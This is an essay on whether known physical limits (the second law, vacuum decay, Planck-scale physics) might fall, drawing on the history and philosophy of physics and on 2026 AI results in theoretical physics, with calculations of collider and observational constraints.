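A law that merged different microscopic states into one could break the second law of thermodynamics. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, creating a temperature difference without doing work. The sorter must eventually erase its records, and erasing one bit at room temperature gives off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, which cancels the gain. If a physical process could merge the two states of a bit without giving off this heat, the sorter would work. Asher Peres argued in 1989 that nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics like Weinberg's would break the second law, so experiments that test linearity also bear on this limit. A machine that broke the second law would still get no more than mc² from a kilogram of matter, but it could use the same energy repeatedly.

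### Vacuum decay

Empty space may have a lower-energy state. Given the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, the Standard Model's equations suggest that the Higgs field could settle at a much higher value, where it would have less energy. Our vacuum would then be only temporarily stable, although it should last vastly longer than the age of the universe. This conclusion assumes that no undiscovered particles alter the calculation.

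The change would begin in a small bubble. If σ is the energy per unit area of the bubble's wall and ε is the energy released per unit volume, a bubble of radius R has an energy of

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε.

The bubble's energy rises until its radius R reaches 2σ/ε and then falls. A smaller bubble collapses and returns no more energy than its makers put in, while a larger one keeps growing, so nobody could release a little of the energy and then stop.

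Sidney Coleman showed in 1977 that nearly all the released energy would go into the bubble's wall, which would soon move at almost the speed of light. The people who made the bubble would have no time to collect any of that energy. Inside the bubble, particles would have different masses, and atoms as we know them could not exist. Natural collisions between cosmic rays have not set off such a bubble, even at much higher energies than any collider has reached, so present experiments pose no danger. If someone did start one, it would eventually destroy everything within the 16.5 billion light-years that light can still reach.

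## Do past revolutions in physics suggest that today's limits will fall?

Today's limits on speed, computation and energy come from theories that replaced earlier ones, and deeper theories may in turn replace the current ones. Engineers have also done things that scientists had declared impossible. How much doubt this history casts on today's limits depends on why the earlier claims failed.

| Claim | What happened | Did it take new physics? |
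|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements can't change into one another (19th century) | Radioactive elements do | Yes |
| The Sun can't have shone for more than a few hundred million years (1862) | It has shone for 4.6 billion | Yes |
| No aircraft heavier than air can usefully carry a person (about 1900) | The Wright brothers flew in 1903 | No |
| Splitting atoms can't be a practical source of power (1933) | A reactor ran in 1942 | It took an unknown reaction, but hardly a new law |
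| Ordinary computers can efficiently imitate any other computing device (before 1994) | Quantum computers probably break the rule | No |

### The age of the Sun

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, in an essay reprinted in *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, judged it "almost certain" that the Sun had not lit the Earth for 500 million years, and probable that it had not done so for 100 million. Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin, reached these figures by asking where the Sun's energy could come from. According to Bahcall (2000), in *How the Sun Shines*, he reckoned that the best chemical fuel would last only about 3,000 years. Gravity could do far better, because matter heats up as it falls together. If the Sun has mass M and radius R, and gives off energy at a rate L, gravity could have kept it shining for about

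t ≈ GM²/(RL).

With M = 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, R = 7 × 10⁸ metres and L = 3.85 × 10²⁶ watts, this is about 10¹⁵ seconds, or 30 million years.

Geologists needed more time than that. Charles Darwin had estimated that erosion took about 300 million years to carve a valley in southern England, but Kelvin's argument troubled him so much that he removed such figures from the last editions of *On the Origin of Species*. Kragh (2022) points out in *Before Bethe* that astronomers also failed to see the Sun shrinking. This was weak evidence against contraction, because at the predicted rate of 70 metres a year the Sun's diameter would have shrunk by only 7 kilometres in a century.

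Radioactivity, discovered in 1896, showed that atoms hold far more energy than chemists had known. Some physicists guessed that the Sun ran on radium, but astronomers found no sign of radium in sunlight. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested instead that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium. Francis Aston had just found that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7 per cent more than one helium nucleus, a difference that could in principle keep the Sun shining for 100 billion years. Hans Bethe worked out the reactions in the late 1930s.

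Kelvin had assumed that energy is conserved and that he knew every important source of it. Only the second assumption was wrong, and he had allowed for that when he wrote that the Sun would not last many million years longer unless there were "sources now unknown to us". Between 1929 and 1932 Niels Bohr suggested that stars might shine because energy is not conserved inside them. Nuclear physicists solved the problem without giving up conservation of energy.

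But sometimes the answer is a new law rather than a missing ingredient. Kragh (2016), in *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*, recounts that the astronomer Urbain Leverrier tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with unseen lumps of matter near the Sun. Kelvin briefly hoped these were meteors feeding the Sun's heat. The true explanation was general relativity, a new law of gravity.

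### Flight and quantum computers

Aircraft needed no new physics. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that carrying even one person through the air at will would take a new metal or a new force. Part of his argument was that doubling a machine's length multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. However, lift also increases with the square of the speed, so the bigger machine only has to fly about 41 per cent faster. That takes a more powerful engine, which engineers were already learning to build.

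Newcomb was willing to question accepted theory. Before general relativity, he speculated that Newton's law of gravity might be only approximate, as Weinberg noted in The New York Review of Books. He was right about that, but he was wrong about what engineers could do within Newton's law.

Quantum computers similarly challenge the extended Church-Turing thesis, the claim that an ordinary computer can imitate any physical computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. This means that n steps on the device take no more than some fixed power of n on the computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor an n-digit number in roughly n³ steps. The fastest known methods for ordinary computers take a number of steps that grows faster than any power of n. Shor used quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. The thesis could still be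 true, because nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly.

In both cases people had overlooked a possible design, so neither gives any reason to expect new laws.

### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in Nature, used the stronger phrase "the merest moonshine".

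Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) quotes more of the context from the Times. Rutherford was discussing an accelerator that fired protons at light elements. A proton that split a lithium nucleus released about 17 MeV, some 25 times the energy of the machine's fastest protons. To break even, about one proton in 25 would have had to split a nucleus. Far fewer than one in a million did, so he was right that this was a very inefficient way to produce energy.

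Neutrons offered a way round the problem because they have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. Later in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could continue without a beam. If each reaction causes k others on average, there will be kⁿ reactions after n rounds, and the process sustains itself whenever k is at least 1. Szilard didn't know of any element that would react this way. Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and other researchers soon found that the splitting releases neutrons. The first reactor ran in 1942.

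The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford already suspected that neutrons might release nuclear energy, and dismissed the idea in public to delay a terrible weapon. This is hard to confirm. If Rutherford did mean what he said, his mistake was to generalise from one method to all methods.

### The ban on changing elements

The rule that one element cannot be turned into another was a more serious failure, because it looked like a law of nature. Alchemists had tried for centuries to make gold, and by the 19th century chemists had good evidence that elements never change. In 1907, Kelvin still doubted the evidence for transmutation. When the physicist Oliver Lodge suggested that reading it would change his mind, Kelvin answered that he had read Rutherford's book and remained unconvinced.

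In 1919 Rutherford reported that helium nuclei fired into nitrogen knocked out protons. Photographs later showed that each such collision turned the nitrogen into oxygen:

¹⁴N + ⁴He → ¹⁷O + ¹H.

Chemists had never seen this because chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per atom, while the helium nuclei carried several million. Their rule still holds in chemistry but fails at energies they could not reach.

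Of today's limits, the conservation of baryon number is most like the old ban, because many physicists expect it to fail at energies far above any they have tested. The speed-of-light limit is less likely to fail, since experimenters have checked it with some of the most energetic photons ever detected.

### Revolutions that added limits

New theories have often forbidden things that the old ones allowed. The mathematician Edmund Whittaker used the term "postulates of impotence" for principles that every attempt to do a certain thing will fail. According to Physics World, he thought all of thermodynamics could follow from two of them, about energy and entropy. Physicists added several more in the 20th century.

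Newton's mechanics has no speed limit. Under Newton's formula, an object with a kinetic energy of mc² would travel at 1.41 times the speed of light. In relativity it would reach only 0.87 times that speed, and no amount of energy would take it past the speed of light.

Newton's mechanics also allows measurements of unlimited precision. Werner Heisenberg's uncertainty principle of 1927 does not:

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2,

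where Δx is the uncertainty in a particle's position and Δp the uncertainty in its momentum. If an electron's position is certain to within the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by at least 600 kilometres a second.

The no-cloning theorem of 1982 rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Suppose a machine could copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩, turning them into |00⟩ and |11⟩. Because quantum mechanics is linear, the machine would turn the superposition |0⟩ + |1⟩ into |00⟩ + |11⟩. Two copies of the superposition would be |00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩, which is a different state. Engineers use this limit to protect keys sent as quantum states, which an eavesdropper can't secretly copy.

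In 1979 Freeman Dyson calculated that intelligent beings could survive forever in an expanding universe by using energy ever more sparingly. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating, and Dyson later called his paper "obsolete" in an email to John Horgan, who quotes it in Scientific American's *Can Science Survive the Death of the Universe?*.

Relativity limited the energy obtainable from matter, but it also revealed far more energy than engineers or astronomers had counted on. In Newton's theory, two point-like bodies would release unlimited energy as they fell together, so nothing capped the yield from a kilogram of matter. Einstein's formula capped it at mc². The gravitational energy in Kelvin's calculation was only about two millionths of the Sun's mc². A new theory can therefore lower the theoretical limit while greatly raising what people can hope to achieve.

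### Was physics ever declared finished?

Writers who expect more revolutions often quote physicists who thought that their subject was nearly complete. The quotations are weaker than they look.

In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, Michelson began his 1894 sentence about the grand principles by warning that it is "never safe to affirm" that physics has no more marvels in store. He credited the remark that future truths would lie in the sixth decimal place to an unnamed "eminent physicist", as Today in Science History notes. When he returned to the phrase in a 1903 book, one of his examples was an anomaly in the weight of nitrogen that had led chemists to discover argon. He was recommending precise measurement as a way to find new things.

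The claim that there is nothing new to be discovered in physics is attributed to Kelvin, but it has no known source in his writings. In a 1900 lecture, he described two "clouds" over the physics of his day, concerning the Earth's motion through the ether and the way heat energy is shared among molecules. Relativity later resolved the first problem, and quantum theory resolved the second.

Hawking did suggest that physicists might find a complete theory by the end of the twentieth century, but he was wrong about the timing. He made the prediction in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?*, in April 1980, though Schaffer dates it to 1979.

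People remember such statements because they turned out to be wrong, so a list of them can't show how often confident physicists are mistaken. The list is also weak evidence about technology, since none of these three statements was about what machines could do.

### The pessimistic induction

The philosopher Larry Laudan gave a more systematic argument in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He listed about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including those of caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat, and the ether, which was supposed to carry light. Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in the ether implied that a bright spot should appear in the centre of a round object's shadow. Experimenters found the spot, even though the ether does not exist.

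Laudan aimed to show that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true. Other philosophers turned his list into the pessimistic induction, the argument that since most successful past theories were false, today's probably are too.

Even if that is correct, it doesn't follow that today's limits will fall. A false theory can yield a true limit. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to argue that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Physicists abandoned caloric, but they kept Carnot's limit, which in modern form is

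efficiency ≤ 1 − T_cold/T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 800 and 300 degrees above absolute zero can turn at most 62.5 per cent of its heat into work, as it could have in 1824. Carnot had also relied on the impossibility of perpetual motion, and that assumption survived.

The induction also doesn't show whether replacing a theory would remove a limit, leave it unchanged or add a stricter one, since past revolutions include examples of each.

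### Kuhn and Weinberg

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the physicist turned historian Thomas Kuhn described long periods of normal science, in which researchers share a framework, and occasional revolutions that replace it. He suggested that people might have to give up the idea that these changes bring scientists "closer and closer to the truth". He compared scientific progress to evolution, which improves species without heading for a goal. If he was right, there is no final theory for physics to approach, and today's limits belong to a framework that physicists may one day discard.

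Weinberg replied to Kuhn in *The Revolution That Didn't Happen*, a 1998 essay for The New York Review of Books. He distinguished the "hard" part of a theory, which is mainly its equations and the phenomena they apply to, from the "soft" part, the picture of reality that people use to explain why the equations work. Maxwell, for example, thought electric and magnetic fields were tensions in an ether. Physicists later dropped the ether but kept his equations. Weinberg suspected that Kuhn had generalised from the one change that fits his account, the move from Aristotle's physics to Newton's.

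Newton's formula for kinetic energy shows how an old equation survives. The relativistic formula is

E = ½mv² (1 + ¾ v²/c² + …),

where the dots stand for still smaller terms. For a rocket at 10 kilometres a second, the correction is less than one part in a billion.

The philosopher Alex Levine objected in a letter that an approximation is strictly false, even if it is useful. Navigators, for example, still calculate as though the stars were fixed to a sphere turning around the Earth. Weinberg answered that approximate theories can support exactly true statements. One such statement is that the error in Maxwell's equations becomes as small as anyone likes for fields that are weak enough and change slowly enough.

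Weinberg's reply is the stronger argument for engineers, but it gives them more reason to expect that working machines will keep working than that limits will hold. Limits often depend on what happens at the extremes, where approximations fail. Newton's mechanics still works for rockets, but it was wrong to allow travel at any speed. In *Physics and History*, Weinberg made a related point about the symmetry between left and right, which physicists kept as an approximation after they found that it isn't exact. But they can no longer use it to rule out a process without checking which forces are involved.

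### The growth of science

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach answered the pessimistic induction in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011) by counting scientific work instead of years. The number of journal articles has doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years. At that rate, at least 95 per cent of all scientific work has taken place since 1915 and at least 80 per cent since 1950. Nearly all of Laudan's rejected theories come from the early period, when the first few per cent of that work was done. Since then, Fahrbach argues, the most successful theories, such as evolution and the periodic table, have hardly changed.

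Another philosopher, Brad Wray, objected that people in earlier periods could have made the same argument. If output doubles every 20 years, three-quarters of all the work ever done is always less than 40 years old. A physicist in 1890 could therefore have pointed out that most research was recent and had left Newton's mechanics intact.

The kind of research also matters more than the amount when judging limits on technology. Physicists can learn almost nothing about the Planck scale from a million chemistry papers, so Fahrbach's argument supports limits on batteries and engines much better than it supports claims about extreme energies. Physicists can at least tell roughly at what energy that support ends, because their theories, unlike Newton's, have a cutoff above which they aren't expected to hold.

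### Is ignorance running out?

Another reply to the induction compares ignorance of physics to a non-renewable resource. Four centuries ago there was a huge stock of unexplained everyday phenomena. Physicists made steady progress by using up that stock, and only a few puzzles remain in view. If so, the pace of past revolutions is no guide to the future.

The comparison fits ordinary matter well. Nobody in 1850 could explain why the Sun shines or why copper conducts, and physicists now can. It is less convincing for physics as a whole, because people can estimate only the ignorance they know about. Kelvin, for example, did not know that atomic nuclei existed. Discoveries can also become rarer because the remaining ones are expensive to make, so a long gap between them would not show that few are left.

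Past discoveries have differed too much in their usefulness to support the opposite extrapolation, that new theories might keep expanding what is possible faster than engineers can catch up, so that technology would never reach its limits. Quantum mechanics led to the transistor and the laser within a few decades. But general relativity is over a century old, and its best-known practical use is a correction to the clocks on navigation satellites. Engineers could probably have found that correction by trial and error.

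### Horgan and Wilczek

In *The End of Science*, Horgan argued that researchers might never again match discoveries as profound as evolution, quantum mechanics and the big bang. He reaffirmed this in *Scientific American* 25 years later, while admitting that he could be wrong. Deutsch offers the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating as a counterexample. That discovery was a surprise, but so far engineers have found no use for it. Horgan's thesis is also hard to test, because people can always disagree about whether a discovery is profound enough.

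The physicist Frank Wilczek, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, made more specific predictions in *How Physics Will Change—and Change the World—in 100 Years*. Writing shortly before gravitational waves were first detected in 2015, he forecast that astronomers would soon use them to study black holes, and they now do. He also expected physicists to find the partner particles predicted by supersymmetry "well within 100 years" and to be "awash in proton decay data" by the end of that period. So far they have found neither the particles nor proton decay. The successful forecast relied on a theory that was already a hundred years old, while the other two need new physics.

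Wilczek based his hope for supersymmetry on calculations of how the strengths of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces change with energy. The three values come close together at very high energy but don't quite meet. When the calculations include the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts, the values meet almost exactly. Wilczek thought that this could not be a coincidence, but only experiments can show whether he was right.

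He based most of his technological predictions on the known laws. He wrote that these laws complete the analysis of matter "for practical purposes", and that no one could have made a comparable claim in 1915, when atomic nuclei were still a mystery. He expected computers to replace many experiments in the search for materials and drugs, and machines to build other machines from raw materials. He also expected physicists to learn to manipulate atomic nuclei as skilfully as they now manipulate atoms, which might allow very dense stores of energy.

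## Could superintelligent researchers find the physics that people cannot?

Superintelligent researchers, meaning AI systems far better than people at every kind of research, could look for new laws of physics in two ways. They could reason better from the data physicists already have, or run experiments that people could not. By late 2026, AI systems had made rapid progress in theoretical calculation. Experiments are harder, because the laws of nature partly determine how large and expensive they must be.

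### What AI had done by late 2026

In February 2026, an AI model helped show that gluons can interact in a way many physicists had thought impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for the interaction, another of the company's models proved it, and the human researchers verified it. In March, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extended the result to gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity. The effect appears in a mathematical version of spacetime with two dimensions of time, so experimenters can't look for it directly.

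In September, Anthropic's Claude completed a much longer calculation almost unsupervised. Theorists work out how particles scatter by adding corrections called loops, and each extra loop makes the work far harder. For six particles in a simplified relative of the Standard Model's theories, Lance Dixon of Stanford and his colleagues had extended the calculation from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (August 2026), Matt von Hippel, a former theorist who writes the blog 4 gravitons, named the ninth loop as a challenge for AI, and Claude calculated it within weeks.

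To calculate a scattering amplitude at nine loops, Claude used a method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with every function that could be the answer and eliminates those that break a physical rule. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on more than 100,000 coefficients. Dixon also verified the result. Each route cost one or two thousand dollars. Von Hippel, whom Anthropic paid to write about the calculation, pointed out in *It Got to My Field* (2026) that published papers already contained a clear recipe for it. He thought the result was little evidence about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

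Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues built a broader test, *TheoPhysEval* (2026), from 50 research problems with unpublished solutions. Each would take a leading physicist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent of them. When the team showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in several of them. Astra had actually solved 49 of the 50 problems, for less than $3 each on average. Raju plans no second version because his contributors had already supplied the hardest well-defined calculations they could.

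In October, OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists. Physicists use this kind of theory, which dates from 1954, to describe every known force except gravity. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), physicists had relied on well-tested approximations, and nobody had proved that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. The proof completes the first step of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems.

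In these results, the AI systems worked out consequences of theories that people had already written down. None added a law of nature. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) calls formal theory a natural testing ground for autonomous AI because theorists can check its results without experiments. But success that is checked without experiments gives little evidence about which theory describes our universe.

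### Checking a proof and checking a law

A computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, but people still have to make sure that it proves the right thing, as a committee of physicists found when it reviewed the Yang-Mills proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the original formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was really Yang-Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

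A law of physics has to be true of nature as well as consistent, and no computer can check that from the equations alone. In November 2026, a Stanford physicist published a quantum theory of gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, replied that the paper did not come close to establishing one. The method starts with general relativity and replaces its quantities with quantum operators, whose order matters. For a particle's position x and momentum p,

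xp − px = iħ,

whereas in classical physics the difference is zero. A single classical formula can therefore lead to several quantum theories with different predictions.

Oppenheim proposed three checks for any quantum theory of gravity. The theory should give the right entropy for black holes by counting their microscopic states, have the symmetry of general relativity, and reduce to general relativity for large objects. The paper established none of these. Oppenheim has a rival theory and used Claude to help review the paper, but he based his objections on specific gaps in its argument. Passing all three checks would not show that a theory is true, because several theories might pass them.

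Intelligence can't extract information that the data don't contain. Suppose theories A and B are both consistent and differ only at the Planck scale. After physicists collect data D, their relative confidence in the two should be

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)],

where the last ratio is their relative confidence beforehand. At the Large Hadron Collider, the predictions of the two theories would typically differ by about (10¹³/10²⁸)², or one part in 10³⁰. The data would then be almost equally likely under either theory, and the ratio would hardly change. A superintelligent theorist might still find a hidden contradiction in one theory, or think of an observation for which the predictions differ more.

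### What better reasoning could find

Reasoning has the best chance where physicists already have a clue they don't understand. Einstein explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit without new data, more than fifty years after astronomers first noticed it. Dark matter and neutrino masses might be similar clues. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that to make such a breakthrough, an AI system would need not only to predict well but also to identify the right question, pursue a risky idea long enough to test it, and build a new theoretical framework.

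The measured constants of the Standard Model are another clue. The muon is about 206.76828 times heavier than the electron. A theory with no adjustable numbers would have only a one in tens of millions chance of matching all eight digits by luck. But an AI system could try billions of formulas, and some would match by chance. A convincing theory would have to derive many constants from one short set of laws.

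Finding a string theory vacuum that matches every measured constant might be only weak evidence that it describes our universe. Measuring each of the Standard Model's 27 or so constants to ten digits would distinguish 10²⁷⁰ combinations. If string theory has 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua and their constants are evenly spread, about 10²³⁰ of them would match every measurement.

Data from old experiments may also contain overlooked signals. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes a 2024 search at the Large Hadron Collider in which an algorithm learned what ordinary collisions look like and flagged unusual ones. The search found no significant departure from the Standard Model. The Yale physicist Sarah Demers says in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* that AI is making it practical to ask new questions of data from experiments whose computer systems no longer exist. However,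 the Large Hadron Collider's detectors discard more than 99 per cent of collisions within microseconds, so researchers cannot reanalyse those collisions.

### Forecasts about theorists

In January 2026 Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, told Wolchover there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI would mostly replace theoretical physicists within two or three years. He expected it to write papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed "pretty autonomously". Cari Cesarotti, the CERN theorist, doubted this. She had noticed chatbots making mistakes, thought students relied on them too heavily, and wanted people to think of new solutions to the hierarchy problem.

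Kaplan has a commercial interest in such forecasts, but the results since January support his forecast where calculation is concerned. Witten has credited Claude in recent papers, according to Kagan-Kans. Cesarotti's point about mistakes now looks weaker, at least for well-defined problems, though the new ideas she called for have not yet appeared. Even if Kaplan is right, a paper can be as good as Witten's without establishing a law of physics. Witten has written some of the most important papers on string theory over four decades, and nobody knows whether the theory is true.

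Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard theorist, is even more optimistic. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that in March he predicted language models would surpass human intelligence within five years. He measured their intelligence by their number of parameters, which is a crude guide. He also suggested that a theory of everything may be as far beyond people as chess is beyond cats. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, disagreed about what AI can do for physics, arguing that language models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists depart from it and ask good questions. But both men thought AI might learn to ask good questions within a decade.

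Von Hippel replied to Kaplan in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological*. He argued that even if AI could write papers like Witten's, replacing theorists would depend on who hires them and who pays for research. He also saw no reason to expect AI to solve quantum gravity and then supply antigravity machines. In his view, a theory becomes obviously successful when people need it to make things work, as they need quantum mechanics for transistors. A theory deeper than the Standard Model would matter only at very high energies. He therefore expected no obvious success until an AI controlled enormous amounts of energy or planned to travel enormous distances.

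A reader objected that a deeper theory might reveal exotic stable matter. Von Hippel answered that collecting particles that barely interact also takes huge equipment. That is a good reply for most kinds of dark matter, but it doesn't cover heavy particles that interact strongly, such as the fusion catalysts Akhmedov studied.

### A collider for the Planck scale

The direct way to test quantum gravity would be to collide particles at the Planck energy. In a ring collider, magnets bend the beam into a circle, and a proton's energy is

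E ≈ 0.3BR,

with E in trillions of electronvolts (TeV), the magnetic field B in tesla and the bending radius R in kilometres. The Large Hadron Collider's magnets reach 8.3 tesla and bend the beam with a radius of 2.8 kilometres, which gives about 7 TeV. The Planck energy is 1.2 × 10¹⁶ TeV, so the same magnets would need a radius of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilometres, or 500 light-years. A proton would take more than 3,000 years to complete one lap.

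| Magnetic field | Where such a field exists | Radius for a Planck-energy beam |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3 tesla | Large Hadron Collider | 500 light-years |
| 45 tesla | The strongest steady laboratory magnets | 95 light-years |
| 10⁸ tesla | The surface of a typical neutron star | 2.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |

None of these rings would work, because the circling protons would radiate too much energy. The loss per lap grows as E⁴/R, where E is the proton's energy and R is the ring's radius. At 7 TeV in the Large Hadron Collider, a proton loses about 7,000 eV per lap, a billionth of its energy. For a Planck-energy proton to lose no more than its own energy in one lap, the radius would have to be about 1.5 × 10²⁴ light-years, about 30 trillion times the radius of the observable universe.

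A smaller ring could still reach energies far beyond present ones. If its radius equaled the Earth's distance from the Sun, a proton at about 3 × 10¹⁸ eV would lose as much energy per lap as it carried. That is several hundred thousand times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider's beams, and magnets of only 0.06 tesla could bend the proton's path. But the Planck energy is still four billion times higher.

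A straight accelerator avoids the energy loss from bending the particles' paths. Conventional designs can provide 30 million volts per metre, so one would have to be about 43,000 light-years long to reach the Planck energy. Waves in a plasma, a gas of charged particles, have reached about 10¹¹ volts per metre over short distances. If engineers could sustain that field over any distance, the accelerator would still have to be about 13 light-years long.

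They would also need the particles to hit each other. The effective target area for a collision that reveals details of size d is roughly d², so it shrinks as 1/E², where E is the collision energy. At the Planck scale it is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶ square centimetres. Beams as intense and tightly focused as the Large Hadron Collider's would produce one such collision about every 6 × 10²³ years.

Superintelligent engineers could remove some of these obstacles. A Planck-energy beam with as many protons as the Large Hadron Collider's would contain about 6 × 10²³ joules, roughly a thousand years of humanity's present energy use. The Sun gives off that much in two thousandths of a second, so a civilisation that captured its output could power the beam. Better designs might also shorten the accelerator. But the radiation loss and the tiny target area follow from well-tested physics, so intelligence alone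 can't change them. A Planck-scale collider would become plausible only if the Planck scale were lower than physicists think, as it would be with large extra dimensions, or if someone found a very different way to concentrate energy.

### Evidence without a larger accelerator

The early universe may have reached energies that no accelerator can. Many cosmologists think it went through inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion. Inflation would have made gravitational waves, which would have left a swirling pattern in the polarisation of the big bang's afterglow. Telescopes have not found the pattern, so the energy scale of inflation must be below about 1.4 × 10²⁵ eV, a thousandth of the Planck energy. The strength of the signal, measured as power, is proportional to the fourth power of that energy. If inflation happened at a tenth of the present limit, astronomers would need to detect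 a signal 10,000 times weaker than one at the limit.

Astronomers also have only one sky to observe. The strength of a pattern has an unavoidable fractional uncertainty of

√(2/(2ℓ + 1)),

where ℓ is 2 for the broadest patterns and larger for finer ones. For ℓ = 2 this is 63 per cent, even with perfect instruments. A superintelligent astronomer would face the same limit.

Gravitational waves could show the early universe more directly than light can, because light could not travel freely until about 380,000 years after the big bang. Existing detectors measure changes in length a thousand times smaller than a proton's width. *Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) describes an AI search that found dozens of detector layouts more sensitive than current next-generation designs, although cost and engineering remain serious obstacles. Observing the earliest events would require different detectors.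 Waves from when particles had energies near 10²⁵ eV would now typically have frequencies of 10⁸ hertz or more, while today's ground-based detectors work up to a few thousand hertz.

Some early events might also have left cosmic strings, which are long, thin threads of energy that would still be producing gravitational waves at lower frequencies. *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini found exact formulas for the gravitational radiation from such strings, using automated numerical feedback on its attempts. AI reasoning can help experimenters in this way because they need to know what signal to look for. Observations of pulsars, stars that emit very regular pulses, already rule out the simplest strings formed at energies above roughly 10²³ eV.

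Searches for rare decays, such as that of the proton, are another substitute for accelerators. The Mu2e experiment at Fermilab will look for muons turning directly into electrons, which under the Standard Model happens too rarely to observe. Demers and her colleagues plan to use AI to adjust the experiment's magnets and target. Mu2e could detect effects of new physics up to about 10¹⁶ eV. As with proton decay, the rate in many theories falls as the fourth power of the new physics' energy scale, so reaching a scale ten times higher takes 10,000 times as many muons.

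A precision clock based on the nucleus of thorium-229 could detect very light fields that make the constants of nature drift, including some candidates for dark matter. The nucleus can be excited by just 8.4 eV, because much larger nuclear energies almost cancel. A tiny change in the strength of electromagnetism would upset this balance and change the 8.4 eV by a percentage thousands of times larger. The clock would reveal little about heavy particles.

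Physicists have also proposed a laboratory test of whether gravity is quantum. They would put two tiny masses into superpositions and see whether gravity alone can entangle them. A positive result would be important, but it would not show which quantum theory of gravity is right, because nearly all of them predict the same outcome at such low energies.

### Three possible outcomes

Superintelligent researchers might find a final theory and confirm it. Strong evidence would be a short set of laws that yielded the values of many measured constants and also correctly predicted something new, such as the lifetime of the proton. People might not understand the theory, but they could still test its predictions. Forecasts that superintelligent science will reach the limits set by physical law could then be based on the right laws. But even with complete laws, researchers might be unable to calculate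 those limits or find designs that approach them.

Another possibility is that AI finds one or more consistent theories that no feasible experiment can test. Non-empirical arguments of the kind Dawid defends might favour one of them, but could not settle the matter. If the theories implied different limits on technology, nobody would know which was right. This might matter less than it seems, because a machine that would work under one theory and fail under another would itself test them. So if no feasible experiment can distinguish the theories, no feasible machine can depend on the difference. But feasibility depends on resources. A civilisation with the energy of many stars could run experiments that ours can't, and could also build machines whose limits we have no way to check.

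Researchers might also be unable to discover deeper laws, and could mistake the last theory they find for a final one. If the missing laws matter only at energies nobody can produce, the limits on practical machines would hardly change. The greater risk is that researchers never think to look for a light or elusive particle or field that they could detect. They might then reach every limit they knew about and stop, falling short of technological maturity without realising that physics allowed more. Missing laws could also impose a stricter limit, as relativity did for speed, in which case forecasts based on the known laws would include machines that can never work.
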